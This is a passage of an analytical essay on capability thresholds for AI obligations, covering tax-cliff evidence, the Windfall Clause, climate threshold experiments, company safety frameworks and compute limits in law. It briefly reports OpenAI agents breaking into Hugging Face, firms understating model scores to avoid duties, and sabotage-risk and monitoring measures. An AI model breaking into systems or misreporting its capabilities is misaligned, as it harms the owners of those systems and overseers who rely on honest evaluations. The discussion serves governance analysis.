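Kleven and Waseem estimated that a 1 percent rise in the share of each extra rupee that self-employed people keep would raise their reported earnings by only 0.1 to 0.3 percent. The cliffs produced large responses from people who would barely have reacted to an ordinary change in rates. In 2008, the government let wage earners choose a schedule without cliffs, and the clusters at the old lines disappeared. There was no statistically significant clustering where the new schedule raised only the tax on additional income.

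Just above each line was a range of incomes where anyone could take home more by earning less, yet about 90 percent of the wage earners in that range, and 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed, stayed in it. Kleven and Waseem calculate that without such inertia, the clusters would have been ten times as large for wage earners and two to five times as large for the self-employed. The mistake was less common among people who had filed before or who showed other signs of sophistication. An AI company with a legal department and $100 million at stake should therefore respond more than the average Pakistani taxpayer did.

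About two-thirds of the wage earners' response came from earning less rather than just reporting less. An AI company could likewise hold back the model itself, not just its test results, by delaying a release or cutting training short. That is a success if theduty is meant to slow development, but if it is meant to raise money for displaced workers, the fund loses the money and the public may lose a useful model.

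Taxpayers also changed the mix of their income. Pakistan taxed people at higher rates if more than half their income came from self-employment, and unusually many reported a share just under half. A developer could similarly improve the skills that an index leaves out and neglect those it counts.

Taxpayers usually know their income to the rupee, but Alder can't be sure what its model will score. To keep its chance of triggering the all-at-once duty below 5 percent, it would need a true score no higher than about 145, five points short of the line. That gap is roughly four months of progress at the recent pace of the leading models. Measurement error would therefore spread out the cluster and move it further from the line. If the trigger earned Alder money instead of costing it money, as AGI would have done for OpenAI under its contract with Microsoft, Alder would have the same reasons to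 overstate its score.

### The Windfall Clause as a sliding pledge

The Windfall Clause, the proposal that AI firms give away part of any extreme profits, was designed with this problem in mind. In their longer report, O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a sharp jump in what a firm owes would give it a clear motive to act strategically as it approached that point. A smoother increase makes it harder for a firm to decide when to start evading.

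In one example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion, and its payment is the sum of the amounts owed in each bracket.

| Slice of profit | Size of slice | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world product | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| Above 1% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Total | $5,000 billion | 9.8% on average | $488.12 billion |

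A flat 9.8 percent of all profits, due once they reached 1 percent of world product, would raise the same sum from this firm but would create a cliff. Reaching the line at $2.68 trillion would cost the firm $262 billion at once, and until its profit passed about $2.97 trillion, it would keep less than if it had stayed just below the line. Under the brackets, a firm at the line already pays $24 billion, and each extra dollar of profit costs it 20 cents.

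The small early payments also give the firm practice in complying and give the charities that receive the money time to set up. They are evidence that the firm meant the promise to be binding, which would make it harder for the firm to argue otherwise once it owed large sums. But few firms would owe even the small payments. In 2018, Apple's profits were about 0.06 percent of world product, too low for it to owe anything, and O'Keefe and colleagues thought Saudi Aramco was the only company in the second bracket.

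A firm could avoid the clause by booking profits in a company that never signed it. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries together, wherever they arise. They argue that this would also stop firms from delaying payment by keeping earnings abroad, as American tax law allowed, because a contract can count foreign earnings immediately.

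A firm might also sell its AI to a company that the clause doesn't bind. The sale price then counts as profit, and the firm owes its share of that instead. This works if the buyer pays full value. If the same shareholders own both companies, a low price costs them nothing, and only the charities lose money. A court might then treat the sale as a fraudulent transfer, but someone would have to prove what the technology was worth.

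Paying out the profits as dividends first would be illegal, because a corporation can pay dividends only from what remains after its liabilities. This protection depends on the pledge being legally binding when the money falls due. O'Keefe and colleagues think it would be, partly because American courts have traditionally favoured charities in disputes over promised gifts. The organisations receiving the money would also be parties to the contract and could sue, which nobody can do over OpenAI's Charter.

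Profit is easier to manipulate than these replies suggest. A company that spends everything it earns on data centres reports little profit, however powerful it becomes, and the report mentions unnecessary capital spending as a way to keep profits down. The report considers using the company's market value instead, which managers can't push down without angering shareholders, but the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

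Enforcement is the more serious worry, because a firm that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. It could outspend its opponents in court or bribe officials. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with a wide reach, making the firm pay the charities' legal costs, and giving the charities a stake in the firm and access to any AI that would help the firm in litigation. They don't claim these measures would be enough, and say the rule of law depends on much more than one contract.

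Investors might also prefer rivals that hadn't signed. The report tentatively suggests letting the firm make its donations in shares and sell new investors a class of stock with a prior claim on the profits. That protects new investors at the expense of existing ones, and someone's return still shrinks if the firm succeeds. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a mathematical study of competing developers, is more encouraging. It finds that firms rarely want to withdraw their support for the clause, even after learning how capable their rivals are. But these firms are simulated, and real boards may be quicker to withdraw.

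### When a single line works better

The best evidence for single thresholds comes from laboratory games about climate change. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid each member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

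An equal share of the target is 15 chips, which costs €6. If the other nine members have each bought 15, the tenth decides whether the group succeeds, and would be foolish to lose €15 to save €6. To cooperate, the players only have to trust that the others see this too.

The problem changes if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, each additional €1 chip reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. With the 5-cent payment, the buyer gets back 20 cents per euro, while the whole group gets €2, so everyone would like the others to buy more.

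When the students knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups reached it. Half of the 20 groups didn't know exactly how large the loss would be, but this made no significant difference. When the threshold was uncertain, disaster was inevitable in 16 of 20 groups and at least 80 percent likely in the other four. Nearly all the students who knew the threshold bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, compared with about a fifth of those who didn't.

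*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports a later experiment with 500 students, which tested how much uncertainty about the threshold makes cooperation fail. The threshold was 150 on average, but the range around it varied. With a range of 145 to 155, each €1 chip cuts the risk by ten percentage points and is worth €1.55 to its buyer. With a range of 140 to 160, it is worth 80 cents. Cooperation should therefore fail at some range between these two, and in the experiment it failed there.

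| Threshold | Groups out of ten that removed all risk | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

Nobody knows within a few points how capable an AI system must be to become dangerous. If developers behave like these students, a shared fear of disaster will not be enough to make them hold back. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, which sets out the theory behind the games, finds that the threat of catastrophe is enough to enforce an agreement to avoid a known threshold. With AI, the parties would have to enforce the agreement themselves. They can at least choose an exact line, such as a score of 150, and set a penalty for crossing it. Barrett and Dannenberg also recommend agreed penalties for climate treaties, and point to the Montreal Protocol,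 which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out.

A line also gives rivals an obvious number to agree on. In the 2012 game, 83 percent of the students who knew both the threshold and the loss proposed exactly 150 chips, and 56 percent bought exactly 15. When the threshold was uncertain but the loss was known, only 29 percent proposed 200, the best target for the group. A sliding schedule has no such number, so developers bargaining over one would have to agree on where it starts, how steeply it rises and where it ends.

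It is less clear whether people try harder when harm comes suddenly at a threshold than when it grows gradually. *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compared the same kind of game with and without a threshold. Groups of students bought 49 chips on average with no threshold, 77 with an uncertain one and 151 with a known one. But the ideal number was 100 with no threshold and 200 with an uncertain one, so groups facing the uncertain threshold bought more chips and still fell further short of the ideal.

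Single triggers are also easier to explain. Employees and journalists can remember "we stop at 150" and can tell when a company has broken its word. Few people would notice that a company had paid $65 million when a formula required $70 million.

Some acts can't be done by degrees. A company can slow a training run by using fewer chips, but the run will still finish unless someone stops it. Giving a rival a model's weights is also all or nothing, because half the weights are useless, and the company can't take them back. For such acts the parties need a threshold, and they have to accept that a model close to it is about as likely to be measured above it as below it. They can move the threshold to choose whether acting too early or too late will be the more common mistake. If Alder must stop training before a true score of 150, a threshold at a measured 145 would catch about 95 percent of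 models that had reached 150, but it would also stop some that were still well below 150.

Alder could combine the two designs, with payments that rise with each point and a threshold score at which it stops training. Its incentive to understate its score near the threshold would then depend mostly on the cost of stopping, which could be far more than $100 million.

### Rules and standards

A trigger can be a number or a judgement. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of legal drafting, distinguishes rules from standards by whether their content is decided before or after people act. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers set the number in advance. A requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a judge decides afterwards whether the driver met it. Under this distinction, a trigger set at a score of 150 is a rule, and "AGI,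 as verified by an expert panel" is a standard.

Both rules and standards can start all at once or slide. A promise to give away "a fair share" of AI profits is a sliding standard. Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from how complicated the law is. A rule can use a single score or a battery of 500 tasks, and a standard can be one vague word or a long list of factors.

Rules usually cost more to write, because someone has to work out the details in advance. Standards cost more to use, for both the people trying to predict a decision and the judge who makes it. Suppose Alder and Birch can design a good test for $10 million and run it for $500,000 each time. Writing "AGI" into the contract costs $1 million, but every dispute about it costs $5 million. The test becomes cheaper overall after two disputes.

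AGI should arrive only once, so the standard would cost $6 million and the test $10.5 million, before counting legal advice to investors and customers. They will need to guess what the panel will decide long before it meets. If each guess costs $1 million in legal advice that the test would have made unnecessary, five guesses are enough to make the standard more expensive.

Timing matters even more for safety. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a rule they can easily look up than a standard whose content is settled only after they have acted. A developer deciding whether to continue a training run can compare a score with a threshold of 150, but it can only guess whether a panel will later find that it should have stopped.

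Rules fit some cases badly. A rule triggered by a score of 150 would catch a harmless model that had been trained for the tests and miss one that was excellent at hacking but poor at everything else. A company that knows exactly what counts can also aim for it, much as it could lower its loss per token by changing how it splits text into tokens. The parties could let a panel overrule a misleading score, but then they would have to pay for both the test and the disputes. They could limit the disputes by allowing appeals only on a few stated grounds, such as proof that the test questions had leaked.

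### Dates and reviews

A fixed date requires no measure of capability, so the parties have no measurement to understate or hire experts to dispute. This is much of the appeal of the end dates in the 2026 Microsoft–OpenAI terms. The uncertainty is instead in predicting, when the date is set, how capable AI will be by then.

Suppose Alder's score is 136 and rising by 14 points a year, so the parties expect it to reach 150 in one year and set the duty to begin then. If progress halves, the duty begins when the score is 143, a year before Alder reaches 150. If progress doubles, Alder passes 150 after six months, has no duty for another six months, and is at 164 when the duty begins. A date based on the trend for ordinary models would have been off by 3.7 years for GPT-6 Astra's score.

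Fixed dates suit duties that can safely come early or late, such as the end of a revenue share. They work poorly for a promise to stop dangerous training, because the date stays the same even if capability leaps ahead. A company can also time its actions around a date, for example by signing long contracts the week before a restriction begins.

The parties can also limit how fast a measured duty rises, which softens leaps better than a sliding schedule does. If Alder's yearly rate can rise by no more than $10 million a month, the leap from 145 to 158 raises its sliding duty from $25 million to $90 million over six and a half months. An all-at-once duty would take ten months to reach $100 million. Alder would have time to adjust its budget, but the workers' fund would have to wait for money it might need immediately.

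Scheduled reviews let the parties take account of what has happened without agreeing on a measure in advance. They might meet every January to decide whether Birch should keep its exclusive rights. The most important term is then the default if they disagree, because Birch can block any change if the rights continue, and Alder can block renewal if they lapse. If capability rises by 14 points a year, holding reviews quarterly instead of yearly cuts the rise between meetings to 3.5 points. If a leap is equally likely on any day, parties who meet yearly will wait six months on average to discuss it. A right to call an early meeting would shorten the wait, but each side would be tempted to use it whenever it wanted better terms.

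Meeting again may do little good if nobody has learned anything. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a ten-round game with 240 players in groups of six. Groups that raised too little money by the end lost 90 percent of what they had left. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. All groups made new proposals and pledges before the sixth round, and some received a narrower range first.

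| What players knew about the threshold | Groups that raised at least $120 |
|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 halfway | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 halfway | 70% |

In the groups that learned nothing new, contributions fell faster after the second round of pledges. The narrowest range significantly raised contributions in the second half. With only ten groups of each kind, the difference between 70 and 30 percent could be due to chance.

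An interim target may also help. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which groups also had to reach a target halfway through the game, which modestly increased their chance of reaching the final one. Alder and Birch could set a target for Alder to meet by their January meeting, and pay outsiders to test its latest model beforehand so that they have new evidence to discuss.

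## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

The leading AI developers already test their models against thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are published policies linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. These frameworks don't use AGI as a trigger. Each sets separate thresholds for different dangers, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer system, so a model can cross one threshold and stay well below another.

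Setting separate thresholds for each domain suits uneven capability. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, "high" for biology and chemistry, and below "high" for AI self-improvement.

### One cycle, step by step

Astra's biology rating illustrates how a framework operates. A model is rated "high" in this category if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI thinks novices get stuck mainly on laboratory skills learned by doing, so it tests whether a model can work out why an experiment failed.

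The second step is to leave a margin for error when testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model's results with reference scores based on experts' performance. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse dangerous questions, which hides its capabilities, so the company also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success.

| Test | Mark | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as successes |
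|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passes two of the four tests on its raw scores and three with the margin.

An internal Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI treated Astra as "high" as a precaution, and according to the card, further laboratory studies could reverse this decision. OpenAI also suspects that two of the tests are saturated, meaning that models now do so well on them that the scores provide little information.

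Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model rated "high" until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. For biology, this means training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what users ask and banning those who keep probing. OpenAI then publishes a summary but withholds a longer report whose details could help attackers.

### Three frameworks compared

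Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is its Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version appeared in September 2025.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | "High" and "critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research |
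| Judge | Chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal councils |
| Consequence | Planned safeguards and published risk reports; delay only in certain scenarios | "High": safeguards before release. "Critical": safeguards during development too | Review of a written safety case before release and, for AI research, before large-scale internal use |

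The companies set quite different thresholds for automated AI research. OpenAI's "high" level requires a model that helps each OpenAI researcher about as much as a capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024. Its "critical" level requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's higher level requires a system that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold at models that could replace the company's whole research staff at no more than five times the cost, or at a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's "high" level while still far below Anthropic's threshold.

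In April 2025, OpenAI stopped distinguishing "low" from "medium" and kept only the two of its four levels that trigger duties, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from that month, notes that the company had not yet specified its response to capabilities at the top level, "critical".

All three companies have also left themselves room to respond to competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Google DeepMind describes some of its safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, since they do little good if only one company adopts them. Anthropic gave itself the most room of the three in February 2026.

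### Why "we cannot rule it out" became the usual finding

Suppose a danger begins at a score of 150 on some index, and measured scores have a standard error of 3. A company can be about 95 percent confident that a model is below the threshold only if it measures under 145, and that it is above only if it measures over 155. If models gain 14 points a year, their scores take about eight and a half months to cross that range, and a company that releases a model every two months has to judge about four of them without being confident either way. Models would be easier to classify if scores jumped past that range from one release to the next.

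The tests also tend to become less informative as models approach the threshold, because most are easier than the task they stand in for. A model that can't explain on paper why an experiment failed is unlikely to guide a novice through a real one, so a low score is good evidence of safety. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because a model that answers written questions well may still be unable to help someone build a weapon. As models improve and start to pass, the company loses its evidence that they are below the threshold without gaining much evidence that they have crossed it. If this saturation doubles the standard error in the example, the uncertain period grows to 17 months.

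In May 2025, Anthropic applied its third safety level, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 without concluding that the model had crossed its threshold for weapons. It said it could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. In a small trial, people using Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people with only the internet. ASL-3 added filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security for the model's weights.

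The other two companies soon made similar decisions. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "high" capability in biology, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In August Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its early-warning threshold for weapons, which Google deliberately sets below the critical level. In February 2026 OpenAI made another precautionary decision, about GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity capability. So companies do use the kind of buffer that Karnofsky recommended, though mostly by assuming that a model may be dangerous when the evidence is unclear.

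Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests that would give warning while models were still a factor of six in scale away from a threshold. In October 2024 the company admitted that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish this margin, because its techniques could not predict one confidently. Under the new policy, staff would instead argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic also found that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Both changes were sensible responses to poor measurement, but they made the decision depend on an argument made afterwards rather than a number fixed in advance.

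Companies can also change the safeguards they require. Eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that few employees could steal the model. That may well be right, but it is awkward for a company to relax a requirement so soon before it has to meet it.

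### Astra and the "critical" line for hacking

OpenAI classes a model as "critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met it.

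Ordinary benchmarks did little to settle the matter. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, even at its lowest reasoning effort, and OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different published flaw from memory.

The more convincing evidence came from attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and gave it no hints. After 29 hours it broke into a version that turned out to lack some protections, and after another 12 it broke into the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. In tests by Irregular, an outside security firm, Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

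Someone reading the threshold more strictly might have decided that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, particularly given Irregular's result. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading despite the delays and extra computing power involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, an indefinite hold on its largest planned run, and monitoring that uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. The threshold was not the only reason for these measures, because OpenAI was also responding to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. But the extra restrictions on Astra itself began when the company decided that the model might be "critical".

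OpenAI had to design much of this response while it was developing the model. In August it announced that it would revise the framework to cover all of training. A threshold is of limited use for planning if the company works out how to respond only after a model reaches it.

### Automated AI research

Thresholds for automated research have been the hardest to apply.

Until February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, the company had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

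According to its system card, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied on a survey of its staff. None of the 16 participants thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. The participants know the work and the model better than any outsider, but 16 is a small sample. If 17 percent of Anthropic's researchers had thought that the model could do it, a random sample of 16 would still miss all of them about one time in twenty. The participants also work for the company that would bear the burden if the answer were yes.

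Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. This was probably the best way to handle an unreliable threshold, since the duty to report no longer depended on the disputed question of whether a model had crossed it.

Anthropic has repeatedly changed its capability threshold for AI research. It added the threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025 and replaced both parts in February 2026. In April 2026 it clarified that a "doubling" refers to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, and in July it revised the threshold again.

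The July revision addressed the case where AI only offsets a slowdown in research. Suppose discoveries have become so hard to make that progress without AI tools would have fallen to half its old pace, and the tools restore that pace. AI has then doubled the speed of research, but Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, because the existing trend might continue. That makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway growth. It also means that a laboratory could depend on AI for half its progress without reaching the threshold.

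METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled is almost exactly at the threshold, and its range extends well above and below it. The threshold also concerns AI capability as a whole, not just well-defined tasks, and depends on whether further acceleration is likely. So even an outside investigation with access to internal records does not settle whether the threshold has been crossed.

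At OpenAI, the rating changed within eleven weeks. In September Astra fixed 78 percent of 41 real bugs that had taken the company's researchers hours or days, a result still below the mark for "high". In November OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covered two successors, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached "high" but GPT-6.2 Sol did not. The November card separates the tests that OpenAI used for the rating from those it reports only for information, which at least makes it harder to choose the decisive test afterwards. Google's last well-documented decision on this threshold was in November 2025, when it judged Gemini 3 Pro to be well below its early-warning line, based on a set of machine-learning engineering tasks.

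*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay from May 2026, points out that self-improvement was the only category in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card that no outsider had evaluated. The same is true of Astra's card. SecureBio tested Astra's biology capabilities and Irregular tested its hacking, but the self-improvement tests are all OpenAI's own. The essay argues that independent bodies should decide whether companies carry on, because the companies have a commercial interest in doing so.

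### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required safeguards for each level of capability. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, summarises the central promise as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The promise did not depend on what anyone else was doing.

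On 24 February 2026, two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced its safety policy. The new policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, about which Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The only remaining firm commitments to delay are in an appendix about competitors.

| Situation once Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model | Duty to delay |
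|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Yes, until the company has a strong safety argument or loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that all rivals at that level have contained the risk | Yes, until Anthropic matches them |
| At least one such rival is careless | None |
| Anthropic can't tell | Left to its best judgement |

Anthropic argues that risk depends on what all developers do together. If a careful company stops and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

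In return, the company must now publish a risk report every three to six months and acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on the claim that rivals are just as dangerous. An outsider must review any report that covers a "highly capable" model and omits important information.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and their number passed 1,000 within a week.

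The critics have a good point about the third row of the table. The new policy leaves out the case of a careless rival close behind, which is when a promise to pause would require the greatest sacrifice. The commitment in the first row may not bind for long either, since no model after GPT-4 has led Epoch AI's index for much more than three months. If every developer wrote the same policy, each could cite the others as a reason to go ahead.

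Anthropic can argue that a promise it would break under pressure protects nobody, and that it is more honest to say so in advance. This is a fair defence of dropping a pause with no time limit, but a weaker defence of dropping short pauses. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks that August, without waiting for its rivals, and still released the leading model in September. A commitment to pause for up to three months, for example, would have kept some of the old promise while limiting the delay to one that a leading company can evidently absorb.

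The revision also brought back something like an AGI clause. The policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The duties to delay and the mandatory outside review all depend on this condition, and Anthropic's executives decide whether a model meets it.

### Triggers that combine several measures

If no single test is enough to base a decision on, companies could use several. Sarma and colleagues prefer several imperfect signals to any definitive metric. They suggest that planners reconsider their assumptions when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

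In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) argues that a system should be credited with general intelligence only if its abilities are both broad and stable. Reynolds starts from the ten-ability score by Hendrycks and colleagues, but objects that it gives every ability equal weight, although some matter more to the rest, and that it records performance at a single moment. A model might score 70 percent on reasoning today and 30 percent on similar problems in a fresh session tomorrow.

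Reynolds would therefore weight the abilities, based partly on how closely each correlates with general intelligence in people. Reynolds would also add three tests of stability: whether a system's pattern of strengths persists when conditions change, whether the system retains what someone has taught it, and whether it makes fewer errors when it can correct itself.

The weights help less than one might expect. Under the paper's illustrative set, GPT-5's published scores add up to 64 percent instead of 57, even though the model scored zero for storing new memories. Reynolds considers that ability essential but gives it only 7 percent of the total, down from 10. The approach therefore relies mainly on the stability tests, and the first of them can miss a large decline. It uses the correlation between a system's scores before and after the change, which would still be perfect if all ten scores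 fell by half.

How the parties combine the measures matters as much as which ones they choose. Suppose a company has three tests for a dangerous capability, and their errors are independent. Each test gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time when the capability is absent and misses it 20 percent of the time when it is present.

| Duty begins when | False alarms | Missed dangers |
|---|---|---|
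| All three tests are positive | 0.1% | 49% |
| At least two are positive | 2.8% | 10% |
| Any one is positive | 27% | 0.8% |

Requiring a model to pass all three tests would suit Birch's licence, where a late answer does little harm, but it is a bad rule for safety. A company could avoid the duty if its model did badly on one test, and a model that forgets everything between sessions would fail Reynolds's test of stability but could still be an excellent hacker. The frameworks mostly avoid this mistake. OpenAI rates a model "critical" for hacking if it meets either of two conditions, and a model crosses Anthropic's line for automated research if it meets either of two others. Tests also share flaws, such as leaked questions, so adding more helps less than the table suggests.

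### Whether several thresholds work better than one

With separate thresholds for different capabilities, companies don't have to decide whether a model is generally intelligent before restricting it. OpenAI could restrict Astra's hacking abilities without settling that question or weighing its exceptional skill at finding software flaws against its weakness at something else. The required safeguards also fit the dangers better, since filters for questions about viruses wouldn't stop a model from sabotaging research. Companies have applied these thresholds several times in eighteen months, while no one ever formally applied the AGI clause.

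Capability thresholds still require judgement. Terms such as "dramatic acceleration" and "many hardened systems" are narrower than "most economically valuable work" and easier to argue about usefully, but a company that wants a particular answer can still interpret them to reach it. Anthropic ran into this problem in March 2025, when it gave up its plan to define each new safety level in advance because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

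AI companies still judge for themselves whether a threshold has been reached. OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had arrived, and now its executives decide when a model is dangerous. The Microsoft clause at least gave another company a reason to object, whereas a user of Claude has no right to contest Anthropic's rating. Governments have started to provide outside oversight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate document for that law and the European rules. But OpenAI still bases its approach on the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic also handles legal duties in other documents, so much of what the companies have promised is still voluntary.

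Companies seem more willing to say a model has reached a threshold when doing so demands less of them. They accepted precautionary ratings in biology when the result was filters and better security, which let them keep selling the model. When Anthropic faced a possible duty to stop, it rewrote that commitment. OpenAI's treatment of Astra is an exception, though it came after an embarrassing break-in and led to a delay of weeks. These are only a few cases, and better measurement explains some of the changes, but they suggest that companies are more likely to keep commitments that require a series of manageable steps than ones that require a single large sacrifice at the end.

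A company can always revise a threshold as its models approach it, and having several thresholds gives it more chances to do so. One remedy that would take little effort is to apply each revision only to models whose training begins after the company publishes it. Models already near a threshold would then stay under the rule that was in force when the company started to build them.

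## Limits set on training compute and training loss

Even a company that fixes its rules before training has to decide afterwards whether a model is "highly capable". Legislators have mostly avoided that decision by using compute thresholds, limits on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a similar limit on pretraining loss. Both quantities are continuous, so someone has to choose the number at which duties begin. That number is useful only while the quantity tracks what models can do, and by the end of 2026 there was good evidence that neither compute nor loss tracked it closely.

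### Three laws and two numbers

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, set theirs at 10²⁶.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Status of a model above it | Presumed to pose "systemic risk" | "Frontier model" | "Frontier model" |
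| Main duties | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days. Developers with revenue above $500 million also publish and follow a safety framework | Much like California's for developers with revenue above $500 million, but with 72 hours to report an incident |
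| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

European law presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses a risk, but the company can argue that the model is harmless. The Commission can also impose the same duties on a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its test results or number of users. In the American laws, the threshold is part of the definition, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. The European design takes more work because officials have to judge individual cases, but it can still function if the threshold turns out to be wrong.

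The laws also differ in who can change the threshold. The Commission can amend its threshold itself. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will review the state's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

### Why legislators chose compute

Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American one.

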